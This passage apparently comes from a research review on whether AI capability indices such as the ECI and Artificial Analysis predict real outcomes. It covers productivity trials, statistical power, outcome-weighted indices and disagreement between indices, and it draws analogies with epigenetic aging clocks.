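*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) rates 50 AI agents with a composite of benchmark results (35%), adoption (25%), online opinion (20%) and the health of the surrounding project (20%). It examines whether these ratings predict popularity, including the number of GitHub stars, which users give to software projects to bookmark them. But stars are part of the adoption score, so the full composite would correlate with them automatically.

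To avoid this, they tested only benchmark results and opinion, using the 35 agents with public code. The rank correlation was 0.52 with GitHub stars and 0.49 with the number of questions about the agent on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers.

A little direct overlap remains, since 825 of the 15,000 texts used to measure opinion came from Stack Overflow or GitHub's discussion pages. Timing is probably a bigger problem. Projects collect stars over years, so many of the stars are older than the opinions meant to predict them, and a project's popularity could change what people write about it. Older projects have also had longer to collect stars, and Gao and colleagues report no adjustment for project age.

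It is also unclear how much the benchmarks contribute. Only 11 of the 50 agents have a score on SWE-bench Verified, and any agent with no published benchmark score gets a neutral 0.5. Across all 50, benchmark results correlated with adoption at 0.05. That figure is probably too low, because some of the strongest agents are closed products whose adoption the authors couldn't observe and scored as zero. Still, the positive result may come mostly from opinion, in which case it is weak evidence about capability.

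### Trials that give workers different models

Employers care more about how much a model helps their staff than about how many stars it has. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. Each was randomly assigned one of 13 language models or no AI, so better workers couldn't pick the better models. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

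Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali also reports an 81% rise in base pay per minute, but that figure comes from dividing the gain by the constant in a regression with control variables, which isn't the average for workers without AI. In the version without controls, workers without AI averaged $0.98 a minute and those with AI averaged $1.47, a rise of 50%. Average time fell by only about two minutes, which could be chance. A few people who finish very quickly can raise average pay per minute much more than they lower average time.

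The differences between models matter more for validating an index. Each additional year in a model's release date was associated with 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). However, Merali assigned the workers without AI a release date of November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The 8% therefore combines the benefit of newer models over older ones with the benefit of having AI at all, and it could be above zero even if all 13 models were equally useful.

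The analysis of training compute avoids this problem by including only people who had AI. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6.3% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less to 6% more (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better methods. Since that split depends on both estimates, it could easily be far off.

#### Better models, same grades

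Merali also had 11 models do the analytical and writing tasks alone. Their average grade rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, they averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. Their average grade changed by an estimated −0.03 points for each tenfold increase in the model's compute, with a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.27.

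People with weak models improved on the model's own output, while people with the strongest models submitted worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali concludes that users pull the best output down towards their own level. The pay scheme may also have contributed, since a score of 7 earned no more than a 5. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average score was below 5 and many people would have earned more by submitting the model's draft unchanged.

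Like the medical trial discussed earlier, this suggests that an index could predict models' unaided work very well but fail to predict the work people do with them.

The benefit also depended on the kind of task. AI raised pay, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The participants had a text chatbot with little access to tools, so these results probably underestimate what current agents would add.

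#### The translation trial

An earlier trial found clearer benefits from compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again with one of 13 models or none.

| Change per tenfold increase in training compute | Translation | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less (p = 0.001) | 6.3% less (p ≈ 0.31) |
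| Grade out of 7, person working with a model | 0.25 higher | No clear change (analytical and writing tasks) |

One possible reason is that a translator can check a model's draft line by line against the original and keep whatever is right. A consultant judging a market analysis has nothing similar to compare it with. The translation trial could also detect smaller effects, because each person did several tasks.

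The time saved also depended on the translators' skill. Merali timed them on a first text without AI and split them at the median. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%. The same model improvement can therefore help one group of users about four times as much as another, and a study that recruited only experts might find almost no benefit.

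Neither trial tested a composite index. Someone with the data could test one by giving each model its ECI score and checking whether the score predicts time and grades better than release date and compute do.

### Trials with software developers

AI can also slow people down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers on large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

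Listing the tasks first was important because it kept the work the same while only the tools changed. Other studies have counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code for the same function.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Self-reported time savings are a poor outcome for validating an index because users may believe they saved time when they didn't.

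The slowdown applies to early-2025 models and to developers who knew their code unusually well. METR (2026) tried to update the estimate with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time (95% interval 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, tasks with AI took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

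METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Task times were also hard to measure because people worked on other things while an agent ran.

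Comparing two models avoids much of this, since nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Comparing models is more useful for validating an index than testing whether AI helps at all, because the index is supposed to predict differences between models. But one pair shows only whether the index ranked those two models correctly, so a study would need many pairs.

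Time saved on a fixed task is also only part of what AI does for people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 to try to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ when people take on new kinds of work. Someone might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but they haven't saved a week if they would never have built it without AI. A survey can reveal such work, but Becker and colleagues' results are a good reason not to take people's estimates of its value literally.

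Productivity gains for individuals may also lead to smaller gains for the company. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output rose by less than that gain would suggest. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. An index might therefore predict coding speed well but company output poorly, so a company should test it against whichever it cares about.

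### The number of models limits the study

The sample size for a correlation between index scores and outcomes is the number of models, and Merali's 2025 trial had only 13, despite having over 500 participants. More participants make each model's average result more precise but don't increase that sample size.

The uncertainty with 13 models is very large. To find the 95% interval for a correlation r, statisticians first convert it to

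z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of independent models, and convert the two results back. A correlation of 0.5 gives z = 0.55. With 13 models the margin is 1.96 ÷ √10 = 0.62, so z runs from −0.07 to 1.17, and the correlation from −0.07 to 0.82.

A correlation of r between index scores and outcomes may be easier to understand as the share of model pairs in which the higher-scoring model also has the better outcome. If scores and outcomes follow normal distributions, that share is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

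| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 | Share of pairs the index puts in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 40% to 85% |
| 13 | −0.07 to 0.82 | 48% to 81% |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 55% to 76% |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 61% to 72% |

The best estimate is 67% in every row. With 13 models, however, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly worse than a coin toss to 80%.

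Related models make this worse. If 13 models come from a few developers, they might carry only as much information as eight independent ones, which would widen the interval to that in the first row. Generation Scotland had the same problem with relatives, but how closely two people are related can be worked out from family trees. Outsiders can rarely do this for models, because developers seldom disclose enough about shared data and methods. A rougher check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the result still holds.

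Merali's analysis of compute uses 316 pieces of work, about 24 per model, and its standard errors treat each one as independent. But everyone who used the same model shared its strengths and weaknesses, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Standard statistical software won't warn about this. Grouping the errors by model would help, but the correction is unreliable with only 13 groups.

Combining several trials is probably the most realistic way to get more models. A researcher would estimate how the outcome changes per index point among the models in each trial, then average those estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. Estimating within each trial also avoids comparing grades or times from different kinds of task.

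### Weighting the index by outcomes

If an index predicts an outcome badly, one option is to rebuild it from the outcome, which is how PhenoAge and GrimAge were built from mortality. A regression would predict the outcome from models' benchmark scores, and its coefficients would become the benchmarks' weights. A benchmark unrelated to useful work would get a weight near zero, even if it separated models well.

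*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform. An AI model scored 60 conversations on seven qualities, and company records showed which 25 had ended in a purchase. The salespeople were all human, so the study tested a scoring system rather than AI capability.

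The overall score, which gave each of its seven qualities a weight of 5% to 20%, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with purchases. Two of the qualities had higher correlations on their own: finding out what the customer needed (0.37) and judging when to push and when to wait (0.35). Remembering earlier parts of the conversation had a correlation of 0.02. When Chen and colleagues gave timing a weight of 40% and memory zero, the overall score's correlation rose to 0.35.

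They had chosen those weights using a pilot of 14 conversations, where the correlation was 0.61. Some decline on new data is normal when weights are overfitted, meaning fitted to chance features of one sample. But the pilot also mixed human and AI salespeople and measured success differently, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

They also divided the 60 conversations into four groups by date, fitted new weights on three groups and tested them on the fourth. The average correlation was 0.29 with fitted weights and 0.18 with equal ones. Fitted weights did better in three of the four tests, but the results varied so much between groups (a standard deviation of about 0.4) that the gain could be due to chance.

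There may also be a leak from the outcome into the scores. The AI judge read each whole conversation, including the customer's replies, and a customer who is keen to buy can make any salesperson's timing look good. Scoring only the opening part of each conversation would be a fairer test. (Whether better timing would raise sales is a question for the later section on interventions.)

Overfitting is a greater danger for a capability index because it has many benchmarks and few models. If the outcome were pure noise, a regression with k benchmarks and n models would still explain k ÷ (n − 1) of its variation on average. With 31 models, that is 13% for four benchmarks and 33% for ten. With all 41 benchmarks in the ECI, an ordinary regression could fit any outcome for those 31 models perfectly.

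In an extreme example, *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) used about 150 benchmark results from only four models to predict human ratings of chatbot answers. More than 2,000 people produced the ratings by comparing over 13,000 of the models' answers and conversations with those of GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings, although correlations with safety ratings tended to be negative.

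But two measures can rank four models the same way by chance. There are only 24 possible rankings, so if the study's 160 benchmarks ranked the models at random, about 7 would match any given ranking exactly. All four models were also versions of Llama 2 that differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size would correlate. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their formula to three models at a time and predicted the fourth, and the predictions were close. They rightly warn against reading too much into this, because the fourth model was always another version of Llama 2.

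Aging researchers reduced the same problem by working in two stages. For PhenoAge, for example, they first used a large sample to learn which clinical markers predict death, so they needed methylation data from only a few hundred people. For AI, a researcher could first combine the 41 benchmarks into four or five category scores without looking at the outcome, and then fit weights only for those scores. Penalised regression can also pull the weights towards equal values unless the data strongly support unequal ones.

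Researchers should then test the fitted weights on models from developers whose results were not used in the fitting. If the fitted weights don't predict outcomes for these models better than equal weights do, equal weights are the safer choice. Even if they do, the new index is specific to the outcome used to fit it, so an index fitted to translation speed may predict performance on unsupervised coding poorly. Publishing the weights would also show developers which benchmarks to tune for.

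## Deciding what to do when indices disagree

Two indices can show similar progress over a decade and still rank two models in opposite orders. Someone choosing between those models has to work out whether the difference is noise or whether the indices measure different things. Aging-clock researchers have the same problem when two clocks rank two people in opposite orders.

### Clocks that agree on age but not on people

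Yusupov, Dieckmann and colleagues (2023), in *Transdiagnostic evaluation of epigenetic age acceleration and burden of psychiatric disorders*, calculated five clocks for 420 adults in two psychiatric studies in Munich. Four of the clocks estimate age, and their estimates correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.93. The fifth, DunedinPoAm, is a predecessor of DunedinPACE and estimates the pace of aging. Its correlations with age acceleration were lower, at 0.55 for GrimAge, 0.28 for PhenoAge and 0.16 for the Hannum clock.

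Age alone would produce correlations of about 0.83 to 0.88 among the first four clocks, so it accounts for most of their agreement.

Whether the study found a link with psychiatric diagnoses also depended on the clock. People with more diagnoses had higher readings on GrimAge and DunedinPoAm, but not on the Horvath, Hannum or PhenoAge clocks.

*How epigenetic clocks tick* (Arpawong, Cole and colleagues, 2026) found even weaker agreement among five clocks in 3,227 older Americans. Correlations between the clocks' age accelerations ranged from −0.02 to 0.53, and between 82% and 98% of each clock's DNA sites appeared in none of the others. Clocks with different sites can still agree, because many sites change together, but these clocks also differed in which genes were more or less active in people with high readings. The number of such genes ranged from 49 for Horvath's clock to 3,204 for DunedinPACE,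 and none was common to all five clocks. The clocks overlapped more in the biological processes they were linked to, with 239 of the 1,453 processes linked to at least one clock being linked to all five.

### When weakly correlated measures predict the same thing

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show that a researcher needs both. Vetter, Junge and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging*, tested 14 measures that an expert panel had recommended for trials, including grip strength, blood pressure and an epigenetic clock (DunedinPACE). The data came from the Berlin Aging Study II, which examined 1,671 people aged 60 or over, 316 of whom later died. Correlations between the measures were generally below 0.4.

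In a joint analysis of 1,083 participants, three of the measures nevertheless predicted death almost as well as 12 did. The 12 had a C-index of 0.65, and DunedinPACE, muscle mass and standing balance alone reached 0.63. The C-index is similar to the AUC but takes account of when people died, and 0.5 again means guessing. Adding the 12 to age and sex raised the C-index by 3.9 percentage points, and adding only the three raised it by 2.5.

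Vetter and colleagues conclude that the measures contain largely overlapping information about mortality. Overlap is plausible for grip strength and IL-6, a marker of inflammation, which predicted death on their own but had no clear effect alongside the others. But eight of the 14 measures had no clear association with death after adjustment for age, sex, lifestyle and ancestry, so dropping them would lose little information about mortality even if they didn't overlap with the other measures. The joint analysis also included only 90 deaths, so it could have missed small contributions. In addition, the researchers chose the three best measures using the same data on which they tested them.

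The most useful measure also depends on the outcome. *Comprehensive cross-sectional and longitudinal comparison of sixteen markers of biological aging* (2026) used the same Berlin cohort but looked at frailty, memory, diabetes and other health outcomes. DunedinPACE and allostatic load, a count of bodily measurements in the high-risk range, had the strongest and most consistent associations overall. But without adjustment for age, frailty was associated with how old people felt, while flexibility and cardiovascular risk were associated with telomere length (the length of the caps on chromosomes). No two epigenetic clocks had a correlation above 0.49.

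### Four causes of disagreement

Indices can disagree for at least four reasons, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Example from aging | Test for capability indices |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two readings of one blood sample differ | Compare the disagreement with each index's measurement error |
| Different targets | GrimAge estimates mortality risk, Horvath's clock estimates age | See whether each index predicts a different outcome best |
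| Different training data | Horvath's clock used 51 tissues and cell types, Hannum's only blood | Apply both scoring methods to the same benchmark results |
| Several dimensions | A person's kidneys decline faster than their lungs | See whether the disagreements follow a pattern, and whether extra dimensions improve predictions on held-out data |

Noise is worth checking first because it limits how closely any two measures can agree. If the errors in indices A and B are independent,

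true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the age accelerations from DunedinPoAm and PhenoAge each had a reliability of 0.7, their observed correlation of 0.28 would imply a true correlation of 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 0.4. Noise would explain some of the disagreement, but the clocks would still be measuring mostly different things. The formula overestimates the true correlation when the measures share errors, as they do when two clocks use data from the same chip or two indices use the same benchmark results.

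To tell whether indices disagree because they aim to measure different things or because they use different data, a researcher can apply Epoch AI's method and a fixed weighted average to the same results. This removes any disagreement caused by the choice of benchmarks, models or test settings. Any remaining disagreement comes from the scoring method, including how much weight it gives each kind of task.

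Whether averaging the indices helps depends on why they disagree. If two indices measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75. But suppose one date-adjusted index has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome, and the other is unrelated to both the first index and the outcome. Averaging the two on a common scale lowers the correlation with the outcome to 0.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.35.

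### What each AI index rewards

| Index | What raises a model's score | Main problem for rankings |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Good results across many benchmarks, especially hard ones | Can underrate specialised models |
| Artificial Analysis | Good results in knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks | Tasks and weights change between versions |
| METR time horizon | Completing longer tasks, mostly in software | Unreliable above 16 hours |
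| Arena | Answers that visitors prefer | Visitors may vote for style, or miss errors |

Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their fields. *Frontier Lag* gives coding models and models adapted for medicine or law as examples. It adds that the ECI may underrate some models from before the reasoning era, because testers did not retest them all with comparable effort.

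Different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can disagree. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1 in June, when three tests of agents and professional work made up half the score. In September, version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy, added two tests of knowledge work, and doubled the weight on private test material to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version, 5.0.1, uses yet another set of tasks. An outcome study that combined scores from June and November would therefore mix two different measures with the same name.

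### How closely the AI indices agree

Across 53 models, *Frontier Lag* found a correlation of 0.934 between ECI scores and Arena ratings (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962), and a rank correlation of 0.918. This agreement is high for measures with such different sources, but it isn't adjusted for release date. If each measure correlated at 0.90 with release date, the partial correlation between them would be 0.65, and if each correlated at 0.95, it would be 0.32.

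The audit also shows when the choice of index can change a conclusion. Its broad finding that academic papers test models well behind the frontier holds with the ECI, Arena or Artificial Analysis. But among papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, the median gap between the two models was 112 points on Arena and zero on the Artificial Analysis index. The audit doesn't explain why. It also planned to compare the ECI with three other ways of weighting the same benchmarks, which would have helped separate differences in the indices' targets from differences in their data, but it doesn't report the results.

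Individual benchmarks agree with each other less closely than the indices do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories). The ECI had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, but it is calculated from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI cautions that release dates also inflate these correlations. Its time-horizon data, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Current models do differ in time horizon, even though it correlates highly with other measures. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracked time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did. The median benchmark explained 62% of the variation in time horizons. Some benchmarks did better than the capability score, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

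### Where current rankings differ

The indices agree fairly well about the leading models. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and three ahead of Kimi K3. The three models are in the same order on the ECI, with scores of 162.5, 161.1 and 157.3. (A point on one index isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so only the order is comparable.)

The indices agree much less further down the rankings. The table compares Artificial Analysis's ranking of seven developers on 4 September with each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data from 1 September.

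| Developer | Place on Artificial Analysis | Best ECI score | Place on ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 162.5 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 161.7 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 155.2 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 156.2 | 5 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 157.3 | 3 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Google | 7 | 157.1 | 4 |

(The places on the ECI are among these seven developers only.)

Among the last five developers, the rank correlation between the two lists is −0.2. Most of this disagreement could be noise. The ECI intervals for Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Google all overlap, so the ECI can't reliably rank them. The lists also cover slightly different models. For example, Artificial Analysis had already tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, while the newest Meta model in Epoch AI's data was version 1.2.

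The indices' disagreement about Google and Z.ai is harder to dismiss as noise. Google's best ECI score is 5.1 points higher than Z.ai's, and that gap is nearly three times its standard deviation, as estimated from the two scores' intervals. Yet Z.ai placed higher on Artificial Analysis. This could be because Artificial Analysis had scored a newer Z.ai model that Epoch AI hadn't.

Willison (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, Luna scored 156.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations. The one-point lead on Artificial Analysis is much less secure, because when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading that month, most models moved by less than a point but one gained 2.7. The evidence therefore suggests that Luna is ahead on the ECI and the two are roughly level on Artificial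 Analysis, so the indices disagree less than the rankings alone imply.

Components of one index can disagree too. Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index in September, with GPT-6 Astra second. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. A firm choosing a model for that kind of work would have had reason to ignore the overall ranking.

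### Whether economic tasks measure something separate

GDP.pdf is one of many newer benchmarks that imitate paid work. If such benchmarks measure a separate ability, they should have their own score. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they do measure a separate ability, using Artificial Analysis data from 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting). Four of the benchmarks are economic and test professional work samples, tasks in a computer terminal, banking procedures and the use of tools in customer service. The main results depend on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

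Zhu first used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. The first of the three factors Zhu extracted accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop Zhu had set as a threshold in advance. The near miss means little, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points.

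The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than one that random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. One factor passed, both before and after adjusting for date.

In the three-factor version, the four economic benchmarks grouped together after date adjustment. But AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, was more closely tied to that group than two of the economic benchmarks were. The factor therefore isn't specific to paid work, and parallel analysis also doesn't support treating it as a separate factor.

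#### The prediction test

Zhu also held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, once using their average and once using three factors calculated from them. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores. The three factors explained 81% and reduced the squared error by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Using more than one dimension therefore seemed to improve the predictions, even though the factor analysis had supported only one.

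This result depended on the prediction method. The three factors did better than the simple average with both linear methods, but worse with both tree-based methods, which predict by repeatedly splitting models into groups. The squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18 with the two tree-based methods. Trees often need more than 96 cases, and here they predicted less accurately than the linear methods even from the simple average. The linear results are probably more trustworthy, but the finding needs repeating on new data because it reverses with the choice of method.

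With the best linear method, the three factors also reduced the error on the eight non-economic benchmarks by an average of 0.048.

#### Why the two tests can differ

Among 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, a second factor needed to explain about 13% of the total variation to pass parallel analysis, but it explained about 8%. The prediction test has no such minimum, so a second ability that is too small to pass parallel analysis can still improve predictions.

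Some of the gain could also come from measuring a single ability with better weights. The simple average weights every benchmark equally, while a regression on three factors can give more weight to the informative ones. Comparing the three factors with a well-weighted single index, such as one built by Epoch AI's method, would test this. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks as predictors, and acknowledges that removing all four at once would be a stricter test.

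Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both tests. A benchmark that passes both measures something distinct, and one that passes neither mostly repeats the general trend. This is a sensible way to find redundant benchmarks, but neither test uses an outcome from outside the benchmarks. A benchmark that fails both might therefore still predict the model with which employees work fastest, and one that passes both, such as a test of Latin rhymes, might be useless to an employer.

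### What a second dimension might be

Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding them. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a more concrete idea of what the second one could be. Its principal components analysis of the data behind the ECI found a first component that explained about half the variation and gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five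 that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

This kind of pattern makes noise a less likely explanation for disagreement. An index with more tests of computer use would favour those Claude models, while one with more advanced mathematics would favour those from OpenAI. Repeating the tests wouldn't bring the two indices closer together.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why one component is so large. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world.

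The deep and contingent worlds produce similar benchmark scores, but in a deep world an index should predict performance on unfamiliar work. In a contingent world, it might predict well only for tasks that developers had trained their models to do, and its link with outcomes could weaken if developers changed their priorities. An outcome study that included some unusual kinds of work would help distinguish the two.

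#### Four axes instead of one

An August 2026 version of the ECI scores each model separately on four axes: abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark draws on its own mix of the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted left-out benchmark scores much better than a single-axis version did.

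However, the benchmark data alone weren't enough to identify the four axes. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts added two assumptions. One was a ranking of the human comparison groups, with experts, for example, doing at least as well as generalists. The other was that a new model will probably be better than its predecessor, with a larger expected gain the longer the gap between them.

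The second assumption is reasonable for estimating capability, but it builds release dates into the scores, which are not used in the ordinary ECI. A validation study should drop this assumption or check that the result holds without it.

### Choosing one index, several or a profile

A profile gives separate scores for different kinds of work. Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Raschka (2026) shows each model's Artificial Analysis total beside its scores in the four categories.

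A profile contains more information than a single index, but it doesn't always predict outcomes better, because its extra scores make overfitting more likely. A reasonable rule is to run the outcome study with each option and use the simplest one whose prediction error on held-out developers is within one standard error of the lowest.

Suppose a researcher has outcomes for 60 models. The squared error in predicting them is 0.50 with one index, 0.48 with two and 0.46 with a four-category profile. The profile improves on the single index by 0.04, which is less than the standard error of that difference, 0.05, so the researcher should keep the single index. The profile would be worth using if its error were 0.38.

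| Result of the outcome study | What to use |
|---|---|
| One index predicts about as well as any combination | That index |
| Different indices predict different outcomes best | A separate index for each outcome |
| Two indices together predict one outcome clearly better than either alone | Both, with weights fitted to the outcome |
| Category scores predict clearly better than the total | A profile |

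The study's registration should include the list of indices, or a developer could try several and report the one that favours its own models.

Most users don't have outcome data yet. They can still check whether the gap between two models is larger than the noise, and whether the same model leads on indices with different tasks. If both are true, the overall ranking is probably good enough for general use. Otherwise, they should look at the category closest to their own work and try both models on a sample of that work.

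## Checking other kinds of models, other users and later years

An outcome study covers particular models, used by particular people in a particular year. An index that predicts how much time closed models save translators may predict badly for open models, for accountants, or for models that come out next year. Aging-clock researchers have the same problem, because most people whose data went into the main clocks had European ancestry.

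### How clocks did in other populations

*Methylation clocks fail to generalize across genetically admixed individuals* (Cruz-Gonzalez, Okpala and colleagues, 2026) tested several clocks on blood from 313 people with Alzheimer's disease and 308 people without it. The participants had an average age of 76 and came from five cohorts in the Americas. Many were genetically admixed, meaning they had ancestors from more than one continent. The table gives results for Horvath's clock among the people without Alzheimer's.

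| Cohort | People | Median African ancestry | Correlation of clock age with real age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65 | Not given | 0.72 |
| Peruvian | 41 | 2% | 0.72 |
| Cuban | 21 | 6% | 0.68 |
| African American | 107 | 85% | 0.51 |
| Puerto Rican | 74 | 15% | 0.45 |

The clock was significantly less accurate for the African American and Puerto Rican cohorts than for the White one. African ancestry is probably part of the reason, but it can't be the only one, because the Puerto Rican result would then be much closer to the White one.

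Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar gap in another 2,545 people. The clock's correlation with age was 0.97 among White Swedes, but 0.85 and 0.88 in two African American cohorts. When they kept only people aged 55 or over, the correlation fell to 0.80 among the Swedes and from 0.85 to 0.67 in the larger African American cohort. A correlation, like reliability, depends on how widely the people measured vary, so these correlations are comparable only between groups with similar age ranges.

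The same is true of AI models. If the open models in a study score between 145 and 155 and the closed ones between 130 and 170, the index will probably correlate less with the outcome among the open models, even if it works equally well for both. Comparing the typical size of the prediction errors is fairer.

The clocks also didn't consistently identify the people with Alzheimer's. In the White cohort, patients had slightly higher age acceleration on Horvath's clock (a median of 1.7 years, against 1.5 for people without Alzheimer's). None of the other four cohorts showed a significant difference on that clock, and in two of them the people without Alzheimer's had the higher median. DunedinPACE did better. Its readings were significantly higher for patients in the White, African American and Puerto Rican cohorts, but not in the Cuban or Peruvian cohorts.

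This is weaker evidence than the results on age. The difference in the White cohort was small and only just significant (p = 0.041), and there were only 43 Cubans. To show that the groups differ, a researcher has to test whether the gap between patients and other people is larger in one group than in another. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another aren't enough. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues calculated that small samples were unlikely to explain the missing associations, but a larger study would be more convincing.

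Averaging five clocks didn't solve the problem, and neither did rebuilding clocks from principal components, because neither method removes errors that the clocks share. Averaging several capability indices wouldn't remove their shared errors either.

It is easier to judge where a clock applies if you know whose data it was trained on. Watkins, Testa and colleagues (2023), in *Epigenetic clocks and research implications of the lack of data*, looked for this information in the papers that introduced 13 common clocks. Horvath's paper gave the country for only 3 of its 39 training data sets. Eight of the 13 papers reported some check across social groups, usually men and women, but only three compared racial groups. One clock trained only on men had an error of 5.3 years for men and 6.2 for women.

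### Opposite answers about the same people

Two clocks can also rank populations in opposite orders. *What's counted counts* (Gibbs, Pilbrow and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared racial and ethnic groups. First-generation clocks usually show Black Americans aging more slowly than White Americans, while second-generation clocks usually show them aging faster. In one study of 674 Black and 3,000 White participants, the Black participants had higher age acceleration on GrimAge but lower on the Hannum clock.

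Gibbs and colleagues recommend caution about both results, because some genetic variants change methylation at a clock's sites for reasons unrelated to aging. If such a variant is more common in one group, it can raise or lower that group's average reading. The caution also applies to the second-generation result, which may seem more plausible because those clocks predict health better.

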